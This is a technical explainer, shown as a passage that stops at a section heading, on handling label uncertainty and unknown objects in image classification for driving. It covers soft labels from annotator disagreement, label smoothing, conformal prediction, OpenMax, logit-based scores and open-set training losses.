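### Soft labels from human disagreement

If the training target for an image is 0.7 for one class and 0.3 for another, even a network that memorises the target learns the right probabilities. Researchers can obtain such soft labels by asking many people to label the same image.

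*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) did this for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cat, dog, automobile and truck. Through the crowdsourcing service Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2,571 participants each classified 200 images. The team shuffled the on-screen label positions, inserted obvious images as attention checks and removed 14 participants who scored below 75% on those checks. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image.

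The team then trained eight types of image network on these soft labels and on ordinary labels, using 9,000 images at a time, and averaged the results. The table compares these averages on a large set of other CIFAR-10 images and on ImageNet-Far, which contains less typical members of the classes, such as a zebra for "horse".

| Test set and measure | Ordinary labels | Soft labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
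| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far, accuracy | 49.4% | 51.4% |
| ImageNet-Far, cross-entropy | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Accuracy rose slightly, while cross-entropy fell by 29% and 38%. The networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. Their second-ranked class also matched people's second choice about 5% more often.

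In another experiment, the team replaced the full soft label with ordinary labels drawn at random from the human distribution, which worked about as well. For the DenseNet network, cross-entropy against the human judgments was 0.32 with soft labels, 0.31 with sampled labels and 0.59 with the original labels. Cross-entropy is linear in the targets, so many sampled labels have the same effect on average as one soft label. A developer can therefore use disagreement without a new loss function, as long as each image has more than one person's judgment.

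CIFAR-10 is a favourable case for soft labels. Peterson and colleagues chose it partly because its images are only 32 pixels wide, which makes people disagree more about the labels. They note that with sharp photographs and distinct classes, people make so few errors that a small number of judgments reveals little.

### Disagreement in driving data

To test soft labels on object detection, Penquitt and colleagues relabelled images from four datasets, including KITTI and Cityscapes. At least 11 annotators classified each object or chose "can't solve", and ambiguous objects received up to 44 votes. KITTI has no explicit labelling policy, so the team wrote one. They left out KITTI's misc class because its labels were inconsistent.

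Exact ties between classes were rare, at 42 of 69,478 boxes in Cityscapes and 30 of 65,711 in KITTI. Ties across the four datasets included person versus rider and car versus van. These counts miss some of the ambiguity because they exclude uneven splits, such as 70–30. Wrong class labels were also uncommon. In Cityscapes, the team found 85 of them, compared with 5,249 objects that had no box. Unlabelled objects are probably the larger problem for detectors trained on these datasets.

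Annotators also disagree for reasons other than ambiguity between classes. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) traces disagreement about pedestrians mainly to distance, poor light and crowds in which people block one another from view. These cases are more like the distant figure than the woman pushing a bicycle at close range.

How annotators are asked can also change a soft label. Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a proposed class, which they could confirm with a click. When other annotators judged a sample of the same objects without a proposal, the average probability of the proposed class was 6 percentage points lower in Cityscapes and 17 points lower for kitchen objects in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. In KITTI, showing the proposal did not raise this probability. Soft labels also vary by chance, depending on which annotators are sampled. If 70% of all annotators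 would choose "pedestrian", the share among 11 of them has a standard error of about 14 points.

Penquitt and colleagues retrained two detectors, RT-DETR and YOLOv8, on the new soft labels, which helped only modestly. On COCO, RT-DETR's calibration error fell from 3% to 2.4%. YOLOv8's fell on two of the four datasets. They suggest that detection losses and settings designed for ordinary labels may have limited the gain. The experiment also excluded every object whose most popular class had half the votes or fewer, and soft labels should matter most for those objects.

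Annotators also disagree about what the car should do. For *CoLT-Drive* (2026), a benchmark of unusual road obstacles, three annotators listed all the acceptable driving responses to each scene. They often disagreed about how strongly to respond, whether to stay in the lane or steer around the obstacle, and whether to slow down for something the car could drive over. Listing every acceptable response at least lets an annotator accept two without ranking them.

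### Label smoothing

Label smoothing softens targets without requiring extra annotations. It takes a small share of the probability, ε, from the labelled class and divides it equally among all K classes. The labelled class gets a target of 1 − ε + ε/K, and every other class gets ε/K. With three classes and ε = 0.1, an image labelled "pedestrian" has targets of 0.933 for pedestrian, 0.033 for cyclist and 0.033 for car.

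Label smoothing limits overconfidence. With a one-hot label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct class's logit and the others grows. With the smoothed targets above, the loss is lowest when the gap is ln(0.933 / 0.033), or about 3.3, and rises if the gap grows further.

Smoothing adds no information about the particular object, however. A clear photograph of a pedestrian and a photograph of someone pushing a bicycle get the same target if both are labelled "pedestrian", and that target gives car as much probability as cyclist. A network that memorised the targets would output 0.933 for the labelled class, not 0.7. Smoothing also moves the network slightly away from the true frequencies. With unlimited data split 70–30 between pedestrian and cyclist, the best output would be 0.663 for pedestrian, 0.303 for cyclist and 0.033 for car.

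As a shortcut, Peterson and colleagues gave every image in a class the average soft label of that class. With these labels, DenseNet's cross-entropy against human judgments was 0.39, better than 0.59 with the original labels but worse than 0.32 with a separate soft label for each image. Knowing which classes people generally confuse therefore helped, but not as much as having human judgments of each image.

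### Backing off to a broader class

When a system cannot settle on a specific class, it can give a less precise answer that is more likely to be correct. People's labels are often more consistent at a coarser level too. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), one annotator sorted camera frames by visibility and relabelled 232 of them about three months later. The exact label changed for 54% of the frames, but among the 161 that received a visibility class both times, 94% stayed within one step of the original. The paper recommends making labels only as fine as the agreement between annotators allows.

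A class hierarchy provides the broader answers. The probability of a parent class is the sum of the probabilities of the classes below it. In the earlier example with outputs of 0.705 for pedestrian, 0.259 for bicycle and 0.035 for car, a parent class that covers pedestrians and bicycles has a probability of 0.964. A system with a threshold of 0.9 would reject the specific classes and report the parent.

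Developers can also assign a reward to each level of the hierarchy. If a correct specific class is worth 1, a correct parent 0.8 and a wrong answer 0, the expected reward is 0.705 for "pedestrian" and 0.77 for the parent, so the system outputs the parent. If pedestrian had a probability of 0.9, the system would output "pedestrian" instead. *Hedging Your Bets* (Deng, Krause et al., 2012), cited in *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024), treats this choice as a trade-off between accuracy and specificity. A later section covers how to include a hierarchy in the training loss.

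The hierarchy has to group the classes the network confuses. If "bicycle" sits under "vehicle" with cars and trucks, the nearest parent it shares with "pedestrian" is "road user", which gives a planner little information. *Set-valued prediction in hierarchical classification with constrained representation complexity* (2022) describes the same problem with plants. The genera *Aquilegia* and *Vinca* have similar flowers but belong to different branches, so the paper's method can return a few separate branches instead of a single parent.

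Backing off to a parent class would have given the Uber system in Tempe a more stable label but not necessarily a better forecast. The only parent that covers "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" is something like "object", so the system would have had to predict the woman's path from her movement alone.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes instead of one class or its parent. The developer chooses an error rate α, such as 10%, and the method sizes the sets so that they omit the true class at most that often. It works with any trained classifier, even a poorly calibrated one.

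The most practical version, split conformal prediction, needs n labelled examples that the developer did not use for training:

1. For each of these examples, compute a score that is high when the classifier gives the true class a low probability. A simple choice is 1 minus that probability.
2. For a new object, compute the same score for every class y in the label set, as if y were the true class.
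3. Count how many of the n scores are at least as high as the score for y, add 1 and divide by n + 1. Call the result the p-value of y.
4. Put y in the set if its p-value is greater than α.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, a class enters the set if at least ten of the 99 scores are as high as its own. If the tenth-highest score is 0.75, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.25. Outputs of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 then give the set {pedestrian, bicycle}, and an output of 0.97 for pedestrian gives {pedestrian}.

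The guarantee assumes that the new object and the 99 examples are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The score for the new object's true class is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The method leaves out the true class only if its score is among the ten highest, which happens at most 10% of the time. In general, the set contains the true class with probability at least 1 − α. If no two scores are equal, that probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

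This guarantee is an average over all objects. A detector could cover 95% of cars and far fewer wheelchair users and still reach 90% overall. As Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, a separate guarantee for each class typically requires many labelled examples of that class, which driving datasets lack for rare road users. Exchangeability is also doubtful on the road, because successive video frames show the same objects and examples collected in clear weather do not represent fog.

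The guarantee fails completely for an object whose true class is not in the label set, because the prediction set can only contain classes from the label set. In the three-class example, the largest softmax probability is always at least one third, so the cut-off of 0.25 never produces an empty set. A mattress will always be labelled as a pedestrian, a bicycle, a car or some combination of them.

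Xie and colleagues prove that if a new object has probability ν of belonging to a class missing from the labelled data, average coverage can fall to 1 − α − ν and can never exceed 1 − ν. In their example, half of new objects belong to unseen classes, so a method with a 90% target covers at most 50%. On a road, ν may be small. If it were 2%, average coverage with the same target would still be at least 88%, and a developer could easily overlook that coverage for the unlisted objects was zero.

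The remedy adds a placeholder, called a joker, that stands for every class not yet seen. The method first tests whether the new object belongs to an unseen class, then builds a set that includes the joker if necessary. The two steps share the error rate α. The test is related to the Good–Turing estimator, a classical method for estimating the probability that the next animal in a survey belongs to a new species. It divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen so far. A driving dataset can supply such counts only if annotators name the rare objects they find. If they skip the mattress or file it under "misc", the dataset loses the record of how often new kinds of object appear.

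## Recognising objects of no known class

A driving system can also assess each object separately, using its existing classifier's outputs. The simplest method treats low confidence as a sign that an object belongs to no listed class. This catches some unknown objects, but a network trained only on known classes can also classify a mattress as a car with high confidence.

### Why a classifier can be confident about a mattress

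Cross-entropy leads a network to learn features that separate the listed classes. If the classes are pedestrian, bicycle and car, a low, wide, boxy outline may be enough to pick out the cars. A mattress on the road has a similar outline, so the network may give it a high logit for "car". Training does not correct this, because the training data contain no labelled mattresses.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the effect with a small network trained to tell automobiles from trucks. Shown photographs of dogs, the network classified many of them as trucks, with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two groups. *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (Mohan, Hindel and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tendency in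 networks that process lidar data. Its own remedy uses labelled unknown objects in training, an approach that the next section covers.

Softmax uses only the differences between logits, so it can also give a class a high probability when the evidence for that class is weak. Logits of (5, 0, 0) and (−3, −8, −8) both give the first class a probability of 0.987.

Because of the same property, training does not directly determine which overall logit level counts as low, so whether unknown objects get lower logits than known ones must be measured.

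### High confidence far from the training data

Many image networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that these networks assign a probability close to 1 to some class when an input is far enough from the training data in nearly any direction.

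For any given input, each ReLU is either on or off. As long as this pattern stays the same, the whole network behaves like a linear formula. The number of possible patterns is finite, and Hein and colleagues show that the pattern eventually stops changing if the input keeps growing in one direction. From then on, multiplying the original input by t gives class k the logit

zₖ = t sₖ + aₖ

where sₖ and aₖ are constants. The class with the largest slope sₖ pulls ahead, and its lead grows without limit.

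Suppose two classes have logits of 0.3t and 0.2t + 2, so the first class leads by 0.1t − 2. The classes tie at t = 20, but at t = 100 the lead is 8 and softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.9997. Dividing the logits by a temperature only makes the lead grow more slowly. The theorem fails if two classes have identical slopes in every direction, which the paper describes as hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

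Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by larger and larger numbers until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the valid range. When the team moved the values back into that range, at least 98.7% of the images still produced a confidence above 95%.

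Real unknown objects had a milder effect. The digit network's average confidence fell from 99% on new digits to 82% on letters and 65% on pictures of clothing, which look less like digits than letters do.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to camera images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. The features that a mattress shares with cars better explain the high confidence on the mattress image.

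Other designs avoid high confidence far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, the influence of each training example fades with distance, so the class probabilities become nearly equal for inputs far from all the examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to a ReLU network and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the training data.

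### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues introduced a term for this problem in 2013. Open space is the part of the input space far from every training example, and open space risk is the risk of assigning a known class there. The usual formula is a fraction:

open space risk = volume of open space assigned to the class / total volume assigned to the class

A classifier that must always pick a class assigns all of open space to its known classes. A threshold on softmax confidence does not solve this for a ReLU network, because the theorem implies that nearly every input passes the threshold if it is far enough from the training data. In a radial basis function network with K classes, any threshold above 1/K accepts only inputs near the training data.

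Rejecting every input keeps open space risk low, so a developer has to balance that risk against errors on known classes. Bendale and Boult (2015) point out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that the definition also leaves open how to measure distance, and they argue for measuring it between the network's internal outputs rather than between pixels. Two photographs of the same car can differ in almost every pixel, while a network may produce similar outputs for both.

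### Scores from the logits

Several methods use the outputs of a trained network to score how unusual an object is, and reject the object if the score crosses a threshold. They need no further training, and three of them use only the logits.

The standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability, max pₖ. The system rejects the object if this probability is too low.

The maximum logit, max zₖ, skips the softmax, so it keeps information about the overall level of the logits. A low value suggests an unknown object.

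Energy combines all the logits:

E = −ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

With this formula, a high value suggests an unknown object. Lyu and Beksi (2026), in *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification*, use it to filter out objects of unknown classes before asking annotators to label the rest.

The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit plus the energy, so it measures the top logit relative to all the logits combined. The table applies all three scores to made-up logits for pedestrian, bicycle and car.

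| Object | Logits | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear pedestrian | 5, 0, 0 | 0.987 | 5 | −5.01 |
| Object with weak evidence for every class | −3, −8, −8 | 0.987 | −3 | 2.99 |
| Person walking a bicycle | 5, 5, 0 | 0.498 | 5 | −5.70 |
| Mattress with car-like features | 0, 0, 5 | 0.987 | 5 | −5.01 |

A softmax threshold of 0.9 would reject only the person walking a bicycle, although she and the bicycle both belong to known classes. A threshold of zero on the maximum logit or the energy would accept her and reject only the object with weak evidence. None of the scores would reject the mattress, because its logits match those of a real car.

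The maximum logit and energy can also fail far from the training data. If the largest slope in the formula from Hein and colleagues is positive, the maximum logit rises without limit as the input moves farther from the data, and the energy falls. Both changes make the input look more like a known object.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult designed OpenMax to compare an image's whole pattern of logits with the pattern typical of each class. For instance, a photograph of a hammerhead shark also tends to produce fairly high logits for other sharks and for whales, but not for baseballs. An image with a high logit for "hammerhead" but without this pattern may show something else.

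After the network has finished training, OpenMax prepares a model of each class:

1. Collect the training examples of the class that the network classified correctly, and average their logits to get a typical pattern.
2. Measure the distance from each example to that average.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a curve that statisticians use for extreme values, to the largest distances. The experiments used the 20 largest.

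For a new object, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and adjusts the top m of them. If the object lies at distance dᵢ from the average of the class ranked i, the fitted curve gives the probability that the object is an outlier for that class:

Wᵢ = 1 − exp(−((dᵢ − τᵢ) / λᵢ)^κᵢ)

The constants τᵢ, λᵢ and κᵢ set the curve's position, scale and shape. The algorithm as Bendale and Boult print it leaves out the "1 −", but their text calls for the Weibull distribution function, which includes it. OpenMax then calculates a weight for each of the top classes, with lower-ranked classes adjusted less:

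ωᵢ = 1 − ((m − i) / m) Wᵢ

It multiplies each logit zᵢ by its weight ωᵢ and uses the total amount removed, the sum of (1 − ωᵢ)zᵢ, as the logit of a new "unknown" class. Softmax over all the resulting logits gives the final probabilities. The system rejects the object if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Suppose the logits are 5, 0 and 0, OpenMax adjusts all three classes, and the object lies far from the average of the top class, with W₁ = 0.9. The weight is 1 − (2/3)(0.9) = 0.4, so the top logit falls from 5 to 2 and "unknown" gets a logit of 3. The top class then has a probability of 0.25 and "unknown" has 0.68, so the system rejects the object. If W₁ were 0.05 instead, the top class would have a probability of 0.98.

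The correction works poorly for negative logits. With logits of −3, −8 and −8 and an outlier probability of 0.9 for every class, the weight raises the top logit to −1.2, while "unknown" gets −4.2. The top class keeps a probability of 0.94. Adding 8 to every logit would give the logits of the first example without changing the original softmax probabilities, so OpenMax's output depends on an offset that training does not determine.

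Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet dataset. They used 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 images from other classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which an algorithm had generated so that a network would classify them with high confidence even though people see nothing recognisable in them. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than a softmax threshold did, an improvement of 4.3 percentage points.

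"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" proves that OpenMax limits open space risk, the risk of assigning a known class to an input far from the training data, where distance is measured between logit patterns. That guarantee does not cover a mattress whose logits fall close to the average for cars. The paper acknowledges a similar weakness with unknown sharks, which can produce nearly the same pattern as a known species. A driving label set with three or four classes would probably make this worse, since each pattern contains only three or four numbers.

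### More accurate classifiers also reject better

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that networks that are better at classifying their known classes are also better at noticing new ones, although one might expect specialisation to make them worse. They trained networks on some of the classes in standard image datasets and held back the rest as unknowns. They then compared accuracy on the known classes with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random unknown object as more unusual than a random known one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing.

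The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95 across the standard benchmarks. On ImageNet, with a wide range of network designs, it was 0.88 for unknown classes closely related to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant classes. Within a single family of networks, ResNet, it was at least 0.99 in both cases.

This suggested that researchers could improve rejection just by training a better classifier. Vaze and colleagues trained the baseline for longer, with more varied alterations to the training images and with label smoothing. They compared it with ARPL+CS, a specialised method that learns a reference point for everything outside each class and also trains on confusing examples it generates. The table gives the AUROC on two benchmarks.

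| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax, as previously reported | 67.7% | 57.7% |
| ARPL+CS, as previously reported | 91.0% | 78.2% |
| Maximum softmax, better training | 90.1% | 82.7% |
| Maximum logit, better training | 93.6% | 83.0% |
| ARPL+CS, better training | 93.9% | 82.5% |

Most of the apparent advantage of the specialised method, ARPL+CS, disappeared once the maximum-logit baseline was trained equally well. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the baseline and the improved ARPL+CS differed by only 0.03 percentage points.

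The maximum logit beat the maximum softmax probability on both datasets. Vaze and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the network's internal features, which tends to be lower for unknown objects. Softmax removes much of this information when it rescales the logits.

Their explanation for the correlation is less convincing. They argue that a more accurate network should also be better calibrated, and so less confident when it is likely to be wrong. But calibration covers only objects from the training distribution, so it does not apply to an object of no known class, such as a mattress.

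Later results also suggest that the correlation weakens among the best networks. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found a nearly linear relationship at low and medium accuracy. Above about 75% ImageNet accuracy, networks with similar accuracy differed more in how well they detected closely related unknowns, and the pretraining data had a larger effect.

### Detecting what is missing

In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain how these scores work. Under this hypothesis, a network detects an unknown object by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A mattress would get a low maximum logit because it lacks features such as wheels, windows and legs, even if the network had learned nothing about mattresses.

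The hypothesis predicts two kinds of error. A known object, such as a car mostly hidden behind a wall, may look unknown because few of its familiar features are visible. An unknown object may look known if it has plenty of familiar features, even if the rest of it is strange. For example, a carnival float built on a truck still has the truck's wheels and cab. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) focuses on the second error and argues that methods relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies that consist of truly new features.

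One approach uses information that the network's final layer discards. A logit is a weighted sum of features, so a feature with a very small weight barely affects it, even if the feature is strong. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) argues that these small weights help to separate known classes but discard evidence that an object is unknown. The method therefore uses the features both before and after the network applies its weights. The paper reports that it significantly outperforms earlier methods on several network designs, and that both sets of features contribute.

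This can recover information that the network computes and then ignores. It can't help with features that the network never learned to compute.

### A limit on learning from known objects alone

A more general objection applies to any method that learns only from known objects, whatever network or score it uses. Suppose a detector measures only length, and known vehicles are spread evenly between 3 and 5 metres. In one town, unknown objects are as common as known vehicles and are all between 4 and 4.5 metres long. In another, all unknown objects are longer than 6 metres.

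Unknown objects between 4 and 4.5 metres long outnumber known vehicles of that length by four to one in the first town, so the best rule there rejects everything in that range, but the best rule in the second town accepts it. The training data are the same in both towns because they contain only known vehicles. Any method that learns a single rule from these data must therefore do worse than the best rule in at least one town.

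Fang and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that when known and unknown objects can overlap, no algorithm is guaranteed to approach the best possible performance for every kind of unknown. They also identified conditions under which learning is possible, so a detector may still work well if developers can restrict what the unknown objects are like.

### Being unsure of the class is not the same as being unknown

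Li and colleagues go further and argue that most current methods measure the wrong thing. Scores based on logits measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose, rather than whether the object belongs to any of those classes. The example of the person walking a bicycle shows that the two can differ.

One study used ImageNet photographs that human annotators had found to contain objects from more than one class. Networks were much less certain about these photographs than about ordinary ones, and the AUROC for separating them from photographs of unknown classes was only around 0.6. But the networks were so confident about images of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, that every logit-based score performed at about chance level.

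Another family of methods measures distance between features, the numbers that a network computes just before its logits. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an object's features lie from the average of the nearest class, accounting for how much each feature normally varies.

Detecting unknown objects from a network's features fails if the network has not learned features that distinguish them. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks to 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because nothing in its training required it to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of just 0.537.

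The team then estimated how well any feature-based method could do. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, information a real detector would not have. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on unknowns closely related to ImageNet classes. They call this gap irreducible, but it is a limit only for a linear classifier using those features. A more flexible classifier or features from an earlier layer might do better.

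Irrelevant features can also obscure useful ones. Selecting the best feature directions for each set of unknowns raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others, so a developer cannot choose them without knowing which unknowns will appear.

Li and colleagues also reject several popular remedies, including training an ensemble of networks and treating disagreement between them as a sign that an object is unfamiliar. They argue that with enough data on known classes, this disagreement vanishes even though unknown objects still exist. In their experiment, which approximated the uncertainty in a linear layer, detection got worse as the training set grew.

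That experiment is a favourable case for their argument, because a linear layer has few parameters and enough data determine them almost completely. Large networks could agree on every car and pedestrian and still disagree about a mattress, because data on known objects do not determine their outputs on other objects. Disagreement may therefore still help detect unknown objects in practice, but this is not guaranteed.

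Another remedy is to model how common each kind of input is in the training data and flag inputs with low probability density. Li and colleagues use a simple example to show that a more accurate density model can be worse at detecting unknown objects. In their example, known objects have a measurement x that follows a bell curve centred on 0, and unknown objects follow a curve of the same width centred on 2. An accurate model of the known objects flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model wrongly centred far below 0 flags the largest values of x and reaches about 0.92.

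Rare known classes cause a further problem for this approach. If a dataset contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat, with every breed equally common, a model that learns how common each breed is will give any one breed a low probability. If dogs and cats are instead equally common overall, the model will rate dogs as more unusual than cats, because each dog breed is rarer. In driving, such a model might flag a wheelchair user as unknown even though the dataset has a class for wheelchair users, because that class has few examples.

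These objections show that the scores measure something other than whether an object is unknown, but they can still be right more often than not. The maximum logit reached an AUROC of 83% on TinyImageNet without training on any examples of unknown objects. How much to rely on this result depends on whether the unknown objects in the test resemble those on the road.

### Unknowns that resemble known classes

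Unknown objects are harder to detect when they look like known ones. Vaze and colleagues created tests that separate easy unknowns from hard ones. For birds, they used labelled attributes such as bill shape and breast colour, so a hard unknown species shared many attributes with a known one. For ImageNet, they used the distance between classes in its hierarchy.

With the maximum logit, AUROC was 88.3% for easy unknown birds and 79.3% for hard ones. The gap was similar for aircraft (90.7% and 82.3%) and smaller for ImageNet (78.7% and 72.8%). The unknown classes' similarity to the known ones had a much larger effect than their number. Increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000, chosen randomly from ImageNet, lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points.

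The 2025 tests by Li and colleagues show the same pattern with newer networks. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that the system accepted 95% of images from known classes, then measured the share of unknown images that it also accepted. Papers that treat known objects as the positives call this share FPR95. Others define it as the share of known objects wrongly flagged as unknown when the detector catches 95% of the unknowns.

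The table covers two sets of unknowns. ImageNet-OOD contains photographs of objects fairly similar to the known classes, while Textures contains close-ups of surfaces and patterns. Lower figures are better.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, maximum softmax | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, maximum softmax | Textures, maximum logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 85% | 71% | 57% |
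| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 70% | 71% | 55% | 47% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56% | 45% | 48% | 34% |

Larger and newer networks do better, but even the best accepts 45% of the similar unknowns and 34% of the textures. Across 14 networks and three sets of unknowns, the average for maximum softmax was 66.5%. The maximum logit is clearly better than maximum softmax on textures, but slightly worse on similar objects for three of the four networks in the table. A score that works well on obviously strange images may therefore not be the best choice for a mobility scooter that looks like a motorcycle.

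Combining different kinds of score does not remove the difference. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis distance to the maximum softmax probability. This improved detection on Textures for some networks, but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals.

The strongest network in the table had probably already seen many of the "unknown" kinds of object, because it trained on a huge collection of internet images before learning the ImageNet classes. Such an advantage is easy to miss in a test of unknown objects. Vaze and colleagues noticed that another network performed unusually well after earlier training on the supposedly unknown classes. Li and colleagues likewise saw AUROC rise sharply for networks whose earlier training included the larger ImageNet collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes.

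This makes the results a less reliable measure of how networks handle truly new objects, but it is also a practical advantage. The internet has plenty of pictures of mattresses, so a network can learn features that distinguish them from cars even if the driving label set has no mattress class. The tests use photographs that mostly show one main object, whereas a car must also find the object in a crowded scene. Accepting only 95% of known objects would also mean wrongly rejecting many objects on a road where nearly every object is known, which the section on safety measurement covers.

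## Training losses that prepare for unknown objects

A developer can also include examples of unknown objects in the training data and change the loss so that the network responds to them differently. Methods that train only on known objects lack such examples. How much the examples help depends on how closely they resemble the unknown objects on the road.

### An extra output for unknown objects

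The simplest change is to add an "unknown" class to the K listed classes. The developer collects negatives, which are examples that belong to no listed class, and gives them all this label. The loss is still cross-entropy, but the softmax now covers K + 1 classes.

*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) traces the idea of an "unknown" output to a 1990 network for reading handwriting. That network had an extra output for "none of the above" with a fixed logit, whereas a modern network computes the logit of its "unknown" output for each object.

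This works if the negatives represent the unknown objects the system will meet. Dhamija and colleagues argue that most academic detection datasets are built so that this holds, but that it doesn't hold in the real world, where the variety of things to reject is almost infinite. They also point out that an extra class forces the network to map all unknown objects to one region of its feature space. A mattress and a deer have little in common, so the class has the same weakness as "dynamic" in Cityscapes.

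### How training suppresses unlabelled objects

Detectors already have a version of this extra output, the background class. It is trained on candidate positions that match no labelled box, including any that contain a mattress or deer that annotators skipped.

Suppose a sigmoid detector gives one such mattress a logit of 2 for "car", a probability of 0.88. The target is 0, so the loss is about 2.1 and its derivative with respect to the logit is 0.88. An empty patch of road with a logit of −5 has a derivative of only 0.007. Training therefore makes its largest corrections at the background positions that look most like objects. The network learns which features distinguish the mattress from a car and uses them to lower the car score. A softmax detector learns to raise the background logit instead. In both cases the mattress's detection score falls below the threshold, so the detector does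 not report it to the planner.

In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) measured how a trained detector scores objects outside its label set. They took Deformable DETR, trained on the 80 classes of COCO, and compared its highest class probability for known objects, unknown objects and background. They measured separation by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the scores in one group would have to move to match those in another. The distance from background was 0.530 for known objects but only 0.126 for unknown ones. Training on unlabelled objects could explain this, but unknown objects might also score low just because they don't resemble any listed class.

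Unlabelled objects are common even in images that researchers prepared for this kind of test. The earlier COCO-Mixed dataset had labels for 433 unknown objects in 897 images. Zhang and colleagues removed a few unclear images, relabelled the rest and found 1,853 unknown objects, or 27% of all the objects they labelled.

The detector keeps some information about these objects. Zhang and colleagues computed another score from its last hidden layer by dividing the sum of the features' absolute values by the number of active features. With this score, the distance between unknown objects and background rose to 0.195, and the distance between unknown and known objects fell from 0.405 to 0.172. Small fragments and image edges also got high scores, so the score is too noisy to use alone.

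Developers can keep unlabelled objects out of the loss by marking areas to ignore, as KITTI does with "DontCare", but someone has to find those areas. Some methods search for likely unknowns automatically. To filter images for annotation, Lyu and Beksi treat the unlabelled images with the highest energy as unknown and train the network to raise their energy above a margin. This probably works best for objects that already look unusual to the network. A mattress that the network confuses with a car has low energy, so the filter would not select it.

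### Equal probabilities for unknown objects

The entropic open-set loss, which Dhamija and colleagues introduced, uses negatives without adding an output. For a known object, it is ordinary cross-entropy. For a negative, it is the average over all K listed classes:

loss = −(ln(p₁) + ln(p₂) + … + ln(p_K)) / K

The table gives this loss for a mattress when the listed classes are pedestrian, bicycle and car.

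| Pedestrian | Bicycle | Car | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.10 |
| 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.17 |
| 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 1.68 |
| 0.987 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 3.35 |

The derivative with respect to each logit is pₖ − 1/3, so training lowers the logits of classes with probability above 1/3 and raises those of classes below it. The loss is lowest when all three probabilities are 1/3, where it equals ln 3, about 1.10.

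If annotators looking at a distant shape split evenly between pedestrian, bicycle and car, its soft label is 1/3 for each class, and the cross-entropy for that label is exactly the formula above. The mattress and the distant shape therefore have the same training target. A network that fits both perfectly gives them the same output, so no threshold on the probabilities can separate them. The difference matters to a planner, because getting closer will settle the class of the distant shape but not of the mattress.

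A person walking a bicycle is easier to separate from the mattress. If annotators split evenly between two classes, the best output for her is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so a threshold of 0.4 on the highest probability would accept her and reject the mattress. This works only if the network's output for the mattress is close to the ideal, which is less likely for objects that differ from the training negatives.

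### Feature length as a second signal

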